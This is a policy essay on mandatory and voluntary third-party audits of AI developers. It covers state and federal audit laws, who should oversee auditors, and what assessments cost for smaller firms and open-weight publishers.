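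INPO's advantage was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the commission an assessment it had made of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Plant managers therefore had good reason to fix problems before the commission got involved. The industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety did not risk losing customers to a rival that spent less.

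Frontier AI has few companies too, but they compete fiercely, and Anthropic gave that competition as its reason for weakening its promise. In the United States, they also have no equivalent of the commission. The external auditors promised in the White House accord will report only to each company's own board.

Customers and investors could supply some of the missing pressure, but only if they reward results. King and Lenox mention fund managers who favored companies for adopting trade-association standards such as Responsible Care. Members of that program were dirtier than average, so these investors were rewarding membership rather than results. A hospital would make the same mistake if it bought an AI product for its certificate without asking what the assessor tested.

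### Pressure or cover?

Supporters of public comparison argue that it shames companies into improving. The Future of Life Institute says its Index aims to counter the profit motive by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Critics of voluntary schemes argue that joining one makes a poor performer look respectable. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell companies apart when they all sign the same code. After an accident, a company can also point to its membership as proof that it took care.

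King and Lenox's results fit both arguments. Companies outside Responsible Care improved faster after the program began, and King and Lenox suggest the program may have drawn public attention to them. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle that public pressure was one of the main reasons the whole industry became cleaner. Pressure seems to have worked on the companies people were watching, while membership gave other companies some protection from it.

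By this reasoning, a joint pledge is more likely to provide cover than a scorecard. All six companies that signed the White House accord can claim the same credit, but the AI Safety Index gives them different grades. Still, the grades have produced no clear improvement so far. Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions, only Meta got a better grade, and four got worse ones. Seven months is a short time, and the indicators changed slightly, so these results don't support the pressure argument but are only weak evidence against it.

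Shame also works only if a company accepts the standard, or at least fears that its customers do. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that release their model weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls. It called open models a check on a handful of companies deciding what is safe for everyone. Axios also noted that several panelists are well known for their concerns about advanced AI, which makes it easier to dismiss a bad grade as a difference of opinion. Chemical companies' records were harder to dispute because their emissions were measured in pounds, but there is no comparable public record of how often each AI company's models cause harm.

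Critics also worry that voluntary schemes delay regulation. The chemical association was originally meant to protect its members from harmful regulation, and Basta mentions the view that Responsible Care began as a way to head off new rules. The record in AI is more mixed so far, since voluntary policies did not prevent legislation but may have steered legislators toward asking for documents that the leading companies already wrote. Anthropic argues that its voluntary policy and those of its competitors helped shape laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice, all of which call for companies to publish safety frameworks.

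Nobody can know what those legislators would have done if the companies had promised nothing. Amodei, at least, is now asking for more law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced the November pause, proposes principles for AI legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has already taken toward them. A company that wanted only to keep regulators away would be unlikely to do this, but one that had already paid for its safeguards might well want the law to make its competitors pay for theirs.

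## Should audits be required by law, and who would check the auditors?

No U.S. law now in force requires AI developers to submit their safety practices to an independent audit. Illinois will be the first state to require one, starting in 2028, and a draft bill in Congress would go further. A legal requirement would cover companies that now refuse to be examined, but it would not guarantee that auditors are competent or honest. Their competence and honesty would depend on who licenses them, who chooses them and what happens after a bad report.

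### Duties in force and duties to come

| Law or code | What it says about outside assessment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions | In force for companies that signed |
| California SB 53 | Large developers disclose how they use outside assessors | In force since January 2026 |
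| New York RAISE Act | Similar disclosure | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers hire an independent auditor every year | Audit duty starts January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state sets criteria for recognizing auditors, but nobody has to hire one | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Only registered auditors may sell certain AI audits | Starts January 1, 2029 |

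The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, but they can use their own staff. The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, also specifies when independent assessments are required, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. A signatory can skip one if the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The second exception is realistic, but a company could exploit it by offering terms that good evaluators would refuse. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on which evaluators should count as qualified and independent, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators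 of General-Purpose AI models*. Meta declined to sign the code, and even for companies that did sign, it calls for tests of a model, not an audit of the company.

California and New York rely on disclosure. Both states generally require developers to assess their risks and publish an account of how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Under California's SB 53, a large developer must also report the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could probably comply by reporting that.

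Illinois built on the same template and added an audit requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it.

### What the Illinois auditors will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit whether it has complied. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights and the company's own use of its models.

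The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, the methods used, and conflicts of interest among the people involved. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

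These terms are much stricter than those of the White House accord. Their main weakness is that the auditor judges the developer against the developer's own framework. If the framework requires a test of whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and staff skip the test, the auditor must report this. But if the framework says only that the company will "consider relevant evidence", the auditor may find full compliance even though nobody ran the test. The developer can also weaken its framework during the year, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

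The developer decides what to redact, although it must describe and justify each redaction. The copy it sends to the state is redacted too, so an official who suspects the developer of hiding an embarrassing finding as a "trade secret" may have trouble checking.

The Illinois law's penalties are small for the companies it covers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the state's attorney general can enforce. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would cost any of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A published report that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

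The first such report could take a while, because the duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

### The draft federal law

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a June 2026 discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would create a class of licensed auditors called independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The director of CAISI, the federal center that already tests models under voluntary agreements, would issue the licenses. Large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the law's enactment and every six months after that.

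Unlike the Illinois auditors, an IVO would also judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. This would close the loophole for weak frameworks, but the draft's test is very hard to apply. Under that test, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $500 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe it might cause would cost $10 trillion. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes, while at 10% the expected loss is $1 trillion and it fails. The threshold is 5%, and no auditor can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell whether a model is above or below it. The draft does not prescribe this calculation, but an IVO would have to make a similar comparison. The test also lets a developer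 justify more danger by predicting larger benefits.

A developer that failed to hire an IVO or denied it access could be fined up to $1 million for each day of the violation, or $30 million for a 30-day refusal. Developers would also have to tell the director what they had done or planned to do about the IVO's findings, and attach the IVO's signed opinion on whether that was enough. But the draft sets no specific fine for doing too little. It leaves the director to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory, so the system's strength would depend heavily on those rules.

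The public would learn less than in Illinois, because audit reports would go to the director and be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the center would publish only summaries of findings across companies.

The draft would also shield IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had audited. A seriously injured person would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organizations would risk a billion-dollar claim for an audit fee. But the threat of being sued helps make auditors careful, and this version would remove nearly all of it. The main remaining check on an IVO would be the risk of losing its license, which the director would have to revoke if, for example, models the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards.

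The draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but not those on what happens once a model is deployed. The Illinois audit covers both, so courts might have to decide how much of it still applied. The block and the audit system would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Since the first audit would be due after a year, there would be time for about five rounds of audits. During the first year, the government would have to write the rules and license enough IVOs to do the work.

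Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 lapses with the current Congress and would have to be reintroduced in the next one. A federal mandate is probably more likely now that Democrats have won control of both houses in November's elections, and the idea already has a sponsor from each party. President Trump, who has argued that AI companies can police themselves, could still veto it. The block on state laws could be another obstacle, because supporters of the Illinois law would have to give up part of its audit, which has published reports, in exchange for a federal audit whose reports stay secret.

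### Is it too early for a mandate?

Methods for testing AI are still unreliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that measure what assessors want them to, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most. If a law specified today's tests, companies could go on passing bad tests for years.

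But much of an audit doesn't depend on new science. An auditor can already find out whether staff ran a promised test, whether a manager overruled them and who can copy the model weights. Illinois requires this kind of checking and prescribes no particular tests. The objection is much stronger against the federal draft, which would have auditors certify that risks are acceptable when nobody knows how to measure them.

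The shortage of frontier auditors is a more practical problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls even the wider field of AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. When California considered its auditor bill in 2025, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that the auditing industry was still developing and that audits were costly, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

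If companies have to hire auditors before enough good ones exist, some will hire bad ones. But accounting firms and testing organizations have little reason to train people for work that no one has to buy. A mandate with a delayed start is a sensible answer to both problems. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 date gives the field about a year and a half to prepare.

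Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, use historical examples to explain how an auditing profession develops. Underwriters Laboratories began in Chicago in 1894, when an insurance investigator started testing electrical products that were causing fires. The city's Board of Trade had earlier set standard grades for grain, so that buyers no longer had to inspect every wagonload. In each case, they argue, someone first found a way to measure the product, and a profession grew up around the measurement. These two examples could support waiting to require AI audits, since AI safety has no equivalent of a grain grade. But their third example, the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, suggests that legislation can help build a profession. They run a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit if legislation did the same for AI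 auditing.

Critics also fear that mandatory audits will become box-ticking exercises. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but it seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The Illinois law leaves companies less room to decide whether they are covered, because its thresholds are amounts of computing power and revenue. But it is also narrow, concentrating on catastrophes like the California and New York State laws do, so an auditor could approve a company whose chatbot regularly gives teenagers dangerous advice.

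Lawmakers are also slow. California's registry of auditors will open in 2029, a year after Illinois starts requiring audits, and by then auditors may be examining models that have little in common with today's. This is a good reason to leave technical details to standards that an agency can revise, but a weaker reason to have no statute, because a rule that auditors must see the evidence and publish their conclusions won't go out of date when a new model appears.

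### What would a mandate fix?

The best argument for requiring audits by law is that the companies most in need of one may be the least likely to volunteer, since a careless company has more to fear from an auditor than a careful one. Mistral and xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, and both got an F. Supporters of voluntary audits can reply that customers and insurers will come to distrust any company that refuses, but so far there is little sign that companies have lost much business by refusing.

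A company can also end a voluntary audit when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic, for instance, does not have to invite METR back. If audits were required by law, a company that dismissed one auditor would have to find another.

A developer with a strict auditor might switch to a more lenient one. Illinois lets developers choose their auditor each year, and nothing in its audit provision prevents such a switch. In Gujarat, the law required polluters to hire certified auditors, yet many violations still went unreported. A mandate could even make this problem worse, because it creates customers who want only an auditor's signature.

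The case for requiring audits of the largest developers is strong, provided that the law starts with what auditors can already verify and that somebody checks the auditors. Illinois's law meets the first condition but doesn't provide for anyone to check the auditors.

### Who checks the auditors now?

The Illinois law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. Malackowski and Malackowski point out that the law creates no license, registry or board that could discipline a bad auditor. They also doubt that the organizations with the most technical skill could qualify, because many have research relationships with the companies they would examine. This seems to go too far, since the law forbids financial interests, and a research relationship isn't necessarily one. But if Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire,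 it could not hire Goodfire for the Illinois audit, though OpenAI perhaps could.

California has taken the opposite approach to Illinois by regulating auditors without requiring audits. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for recognizing IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough expertise and is free from control by the companies it assesses. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

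A second California law creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks controls needed to comply with state law. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor and refer the case for prosecution. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or negotiate a job with a client while working on its audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterward, but the summary of the final law doesn't include that rule. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the agency estimated that running the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

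Virginia legislators have ordered a study of how to license AI auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the bills in Illinois and California.

Evaluators have written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, argues that organizations working inside AI companies should keep full editorial control. It also says they should not be owned by a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

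The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) considers it full of loopholes. He argues that its employment check misses pending job offers, recent jobs and past consulting, and that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. As an example, he imagines a man who helps to found an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organization. Their father, who was asked to invest in the company, funds the organization through his charity. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

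California's registry should catch the job offer, at least for covered audits. He also objects that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. Fixing that would require changing who chooses the auditor, because rules about jobs or shares wouldn't address it.

### Three ways to oversee auditors

One model is the licensing system in the federal draft. Another is the clearinghouse proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A third would copy the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the "auditor of auditors" that Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed.

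| | Licensing under the federal draft | Clearinghouse | Board on the accounting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who approves auditors** | The director of CAISI | The clearinghouse, through formal accreditation | The board, which registers firms and inspects their work |
| **Who assigns them** | The developer picks from licensed IVOs | The clearinghouse | The company's own audit committee picks a registered firm |
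| **Who pays** | The developer hires the IVO, and both may owe fees to the government | Developers that opt in to an industry fee | The company pays its auditor, and a levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board |

Only the clearinghouse takes the choice of auditor away from the company, which makes it the closest of the three to the system that reduced false reports in Gujarat. But the clearinghouse's fee is optional, so probably only the careful developers would join unless a law required audits and accepted only those the clearinghouse had assigned.

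Political pressure is also a risk. The Federation's memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so it prefers private auditors under government oversight to testing by the agencies themselves. But a clearinghouse that answers to the government could face the same pressure when it decides which auditors to accredit or which one to send to a politically connected company. The director of CAISI would have similar power under the federal draft.

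Under the accounting model, companies choose their own auditors, but the board inspects a sample of each audit firm's work, publishes part of what it finds, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. This gives auditors a reason to be careful. The inspections resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat. An AI board could have a second team repeat some of an auditor's safety tests, or read the same logs to see whether the first team missed anything.

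Financial audits also have consequences for the company. Investors can read the auditor's opinion, and American regulators generally won't accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has concluded that they are wrong. The company has to correct them or risk losing its stock exchange listing. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule that a developer can't release its next frontier model until an auditor has approved its safeguards. Neither Illinois nor the federal draft requires this. Such a rule would make an audit very hard to ignore, but it would also give developers far more reason to press for a favorable opinion, and an auditor's mistake could delay a safe and useful model for months.

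The clearinghouse would also need some rule of this kind, because assigning auditors neutrally makes their reports more trustworthy but doesn't require anyone to act on them. At a minimum, a law could require the developer to respond publicly to each serious finding and allow the auditor to publish its view of the response. The federal draft already calls for such an exchange every six months, but would keep it private among the developer, the IVO and the government.

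The Center for Democracy and Technology proposes general conditions for effective assessment rather than backing a single institution. It warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". The federal draft is open to the second criticism because it would keep audit reports secret and make it almost impossible to sue an auditor who missed something.

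A public body could also combine the three models by accrediting auditors, assigning one to each developer for several years at a fixed fee, and sending a second team to repeat part of the work. Because so few organizations are qualified, the same ones might have to both conduct audits and check one another's audits at different companies. They would then have some reason to be lenient with each other, so the public body would need its own technical staff.

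## Should assessments extend beyond the largest firms?

The Illinois audit duty covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only six companies signed the White House accord. Some smaller firms also need outside assessment, because their models could cause severe harm or because their products affect people's health, jobs or rights. But most of these firms need something much cheaper than a full audit.

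The phrase "smaller firms" can refer to three groups, which create different risks:

- *Small developers* train capable models of their own but have few staff or little revenue.
- *Open-weight publishers* let anyone download their models' weights. Some are small, while others, such as Meta, are very large.
- *Product builders* sell software that runs on another company's model, such as a tool that ranks job applicants.

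A company can belong to more than one group. Mistral trains its own models, publishes the weights of many of them, and is small compared with Google.

### Where the rules draw the line

American state laws on frontier AI set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations, and for the developer's annual revenue. States that followed California's template chose the same figures, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois puts most of its obligations on developers above the revenue threshold, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains.

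The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for computing power and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based partly on how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has wide reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is meant for companies above the systemic-risk threshold, but others may sign it voluntarily, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025).

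| Rule | Threshold | Who falls on each side |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in revenue | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are above. A start-up with an equally powerful model and $20 million in revenue avoids the heaviest duties. |
| EU systemic-risk rules | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | The same start-up is above. Nearly all product builders are below. |
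| EU relief for small and medium firms | Fewer than 250 staff, and turnover up to €50 million or a balance sheet up to €43 million | A developer with 40 staff and €10 million in turnover qualifies. |
| EU relief for "small mid-caps" | Fewer than 750 staff, and turnover up to €150 million or a balance sheet up to €129 million | A developer with 400 staff and €100 million in turnover qualifies. OpenAI does not. |

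Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek's V3 model, from 2024, uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Engineers usually estimate six operations per parameter per token, so training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the states'. Yet in early 2025 R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, came close on tests of mathematics and coding to OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the states'.

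Brundage and colleagues point out that the computing power used to run a model has become more important, and a threshold based on training misses it. They define frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. That definition would have covered R1. But a developer can't know whether a model will meet it before testing the model, while it can calculate computing power in advance. This is one reason legislators prefer computing power, though it is the cruder measure.

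Revenue is a good guide to whether a company can afford an assessment, but not to whether it needs one. American securities regulators faced a similar choice in 2020, when they exempted more low-revenue companies from a costly audit requirement. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) explains that they had in mind firms such as biotechnology companies, which can spend years developing a product before they sell anything. The exemption makes sense for financial accounts because a company with low revenue has less revenue to misreport, but an AI start-up with no sales can still have a dangerous model.

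### The case for including smaller firms

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon could do the same harm whether a start-up or Google trained it. Brundage and colleagues add that some systems could be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general tests. For example, a model trained on the genomes of viruses might be unable to hold a conversation, and its developer might have ten employees. A rule based only on the developer's size or the model's general ability would miss it.

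How customers use a product matters too. A 12-person company could sell a hiring tool that large employers use to rank a million applicants. If the tool wrongly rejects 1% of them, 10,000 people lose a fair chance at a job.

Partial participation can also put the firms that take part at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies sell customer-service agents. One pays for an assessment and publishes the three faults that the assessor found. The other skips the assessment and charges less. Customers may conclude that the second company's agent has fewer faults. If both had to publish results from the same test, the first company would no longer be at a disadvantage for disclosing its faults.

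Buyers need comparable results from large and small developers. A hospital choosing between two tools that summarize medical records wants to know how often each one leaves out an allergy, whatever the size of the company selling it. Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments, warns that the market will have gaps if smaller developers can't afford to take part. The hospital could get its answer from a shared test of the two tools, which costs far less than auditing both companies.

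### What assessments cost

Suppose every company needs the same $200,000 assessment. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, 0.04% for one at the $500 million threshold, and 10% for one with $2 million. For the smallest company, the assessment could easily cost more than its annual profit.

Prices vary with what the buyer gets. ISMS.online's *What Does ISO 42001 Certification Actually Cost?* and Elevate Consult's *Is Managed ISO 42001 Compliance Support Worth Your Budget?* give estimates for certification under ISO 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, but both companies sell related services. Contracts are better evidence. Serbia's Office for IT and eGovernment's *Contract Award* (2025) records what one public body agreed to pay for help implementing ISO 42001. The UK's National Audit Office (2025) hired an auditor to recertify it under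 ISO 27001, an older standard for information security, and Ofqual (2024), England's exam regulator, advertised a similar contract.

The table also includes list prices from BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025). BSI, a certifier, was still seeking the EU's permission to assess high-risk AI systems when it published these prices. The BSI figure in the table assumes a very small firm with one site, five days assessing the firm's quality management and the minimum three days assessing one system's documentation.

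| What the buyer gets | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI management certificate, 1–50 staff | £8,000–£15,000 | Estimate by ISMS.online |
| The same, 51–250 staff | £15,000–£30,000 | Estimate by ISMS.online |
| The same, 50–200 staff | $85,000–$150,000 | Estimate by Elevate Consult |
| 186 days of help with the AI standard | $58,600 | Serbian contract |
| Security recertification, three years | £35,000 | National Audit Office contract |
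| Security certification, five years | £18,000 | Value in Ofqual's tender |
| EU assessment of one AI system | About €34,300, or €27,400 after a 20% discount | BSI's list prices |

The two estimates for medium-sized firms differ by a factor of about four, probably because Elevate Consult counts much more of the preparation. It expects a medium-sized company's staff to spend three to six full-time months on the project, so the auditor's fee may be the smaller part of the cost. A company that already keeps good records will pay much less than one that has to start from nothing.

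Experts disagreed on the same question about the EU's AI Act. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated up to €400,000 for a small firm. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) explains that he included a quality management system, which costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff called this "misleading", arguing that most companies that make AI systems already have one. That may be true of most companies, but a new start-up is less likely to have one.

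All these prices are for narrower work than a frontier audit. Even the lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost $300,000 to $600,000, or 15% to 30% of the $2 million company's revenue.

### What happened to small companies under an audit law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse, offers evidence on how audit costs affect small companies. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reports early figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Companies with a stock market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. Fees as a share of revenue fell steadily as company size increased, and a table in RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* gives 56 cents for companies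 worth $75 million to $250 million. These figures cover the whole audit, and smaller companies would have paid proportionally more even without the Act.

Fox News also reports that RAND researchers linked the higher costs to more small companies leaving the stock market. A company that goes private no longer has to meet the requirement but can continue its business as before. An AI law could similarly lead developers to move to another state if moving exempted them, so Illinois and its neighbors would do better with a common rule.

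Congress later exempted many smaller companies from one of the Act's most expensive requirements, that an outside auditor check a company's internal financial controls. GAO studied 96 companies and found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. The sample was not meant to represent all listed companies, but the increase is close to the $200,000 cost of the hypothetical assessment.

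The exemption may have made companies' accounts less reliable. GAO looked at 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses in them, compared with 26 of the other 44 (59%). All 100 had already made errors, so these figures can't show whether exempt companies make more errors. GAO's 2013 report did find more corrections among exempt companies, but those companies are also smaller, which could explain part of the difference.

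### Too many firms, too few assessors

Even with unlimited funding, there would not be enough assessors. A few hundred people specialize in outside assessments of frontier AI. If 300 specialists work in teams of six and each assessment takes three months, the 50 teams could complete 200 assessments a year. If 5,000 product builders each asked for one, the teams would need 25 years to complete them.

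Accountants and security testers could handle many of the simpler products, so the actual queue would be shorter. But a specialist examining a harmless office tool can't examine a frontier model at the same time. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors already choose their work partly by how dangerous a system might be and how much they can learn from it.

Most assessments of small firms would also prevent relatively little harm. Suppose an assessor finds a fault that would injure one user in 100,000. Fixing it would prevent 5,000 injuries in a chatbot with 500 million users, but an average of only 0.1 in a product with 10,000 users. This reasoning applies to everyday harms, which grow with the number of users, but not to a model that could help cause a catastrophe, since a single malicious user may be enough.

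Critics also worry that audits protect large companies from competition. Brundage and colleagues accept that start-ups unable to afford even a basic audit might not launch their products, and a large developer might welcome a rule that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The Illinois law is a poor example of this because it exempts companies below $500 million. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that much of the technology industry lobbied against the law but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. There would be better grounds to suspect them of trying to burden competitors if they asked legislators to remove the exemption.

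Scorecards based on public information require nothing from the company, but they favor firms with staff to write documents. Mistral's F from the Future of Life Institute partly reflected the lack of a published safety policy, and the same bias may affect the OECD's finding that larger firms have more advanced practices. Small firms can still score well. Writer and AI21 Labs, both much smaller than Google, took second and third place in the 2025 Transparency Index after they answered a fixed set of questions. Scorers could therefore send small firms a short questionnaire, or interview the chief engineer for an hour, before concluding that a practice is missing.

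### Small developers: test first, audit if necessary

A small developer's model may be harmless or as dangerous as any in the world, and testing is the only way to find out. The sensible first step is therefore a short, standard, publicly funded test for dangerous abilities. The assessment could end there unless the model shows such abilities, in which case the developer should be examined as thoroughly as a large company and get help paying for it.

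The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill which Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced, would provide some of the necessary equipment by creating public testbeds for AI systems, open to "companies of all sizes". It calls for automated tests in versions that need high, medium and low computing power, so a developer could start with the least demanding. The testing would be voluntary, so a developer that suspected its model was dangerous could stay away. Lawmakers would have to make the first test compulsory to reach such a company.

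Subsidies could then pay for the deeper examinations. BSI's discounts of 10% to 20% would reduce a $200,000 bill to $160,000 at best. Brundage and colleagues suggest that even a small levy on the industry could pay for many more assessments. A levy of 0.01% on a company with $10 billion in revenue would raise $1 million, enough for five assessments at $200,000 each. Large developers would object to funding their competitors' audits, though they would also suffer if a start-up's model caused a disaster and the public lost trust in AI.

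The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets small firms and small mid-caps submit less detailed reports on their models, but keeps most of its substantive requirements for them. Being small does not by itself exempt a firm from outside evaluation. These firms may ask the EU's AI Office for help finding and supporting outside evaluators, though the office doesn't have to provide it. Easing reporting rather than evaluation seems right, because a shorter report saves staff time without hiding a dangerous ability from a tester.

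The code's exemption for models at least as safe as a "reference model", usually one already assessed, is of limited use to small developers. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and its developer must foresee no materially different danger. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which the code assumes if the reference model is its own. Google could therefore compare a small new model with a larger one it has already assessed, but a start-up with no earlier models would need detailed information from a competitor.

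If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. A start-up that depended on a competitor's model could face a large, unexpected bill because of something discovered about that model.

### Open-weight publishers: assess before release

A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a fault for everyone at once, but an open-weight publisher has no control over copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further. Assessment is therefore most useful before release, and the assessor should test what the model could do after a determined user has modified it.

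OpenAI did something like this for its downloadable gpt-oss model. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside experts reviewed drafts of the company's assessment of how further training could increase certain dangerous abilities, and they recommended changes. A small publisher could ask for the same kind of review, which is cheaper than an audit because the experts examine one model and one decision instead of the whole company.

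Many open-weight models need much less than this. If a new model is weaker than one that anyone can already download, publishing it gives criminals little they don't already have. Samwald and colleagues apply this logic to theft, exempting a model from the code's security rules if it is less capable than a downloadable one. A pre-release assessor could use the same comparison to decide how thoroughly to test a model. The comparison should cover each dangerous ability separately, because a model with poor overall scores could still be the best available at designing toxins.

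Publishing a model's weights also lets outsiders test them later without a contract or the publisher's permission. A government institute could test a few popular models, chosen at random, each month and publish the results. These tests would warn users and identify careless publishers, but dangerous copies would remain in circulation. The tests also wouldn't reveal how the company trained the model or whether managers ignored a warning.

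### Product builders: start from someone else's audit

Product builders are by far the largest group, and many of them use the same few models. An auditor could examine each model and its developer once, and the product builders could then test only what they have added. Suppose 100 firms build on one model. A $400,000 audit of the developer and a $10,000 test of each firm's product would cost $1.4 million in total, or $14,000 per firm. Assessing each firm separately at $200,000 would cost $20 million.

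This works only if each product builder tests its own instructions, data and tools together with the model, and learns when the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool called stampr-AI that checks for such changes by comparing a model's "fingerprints" over time.

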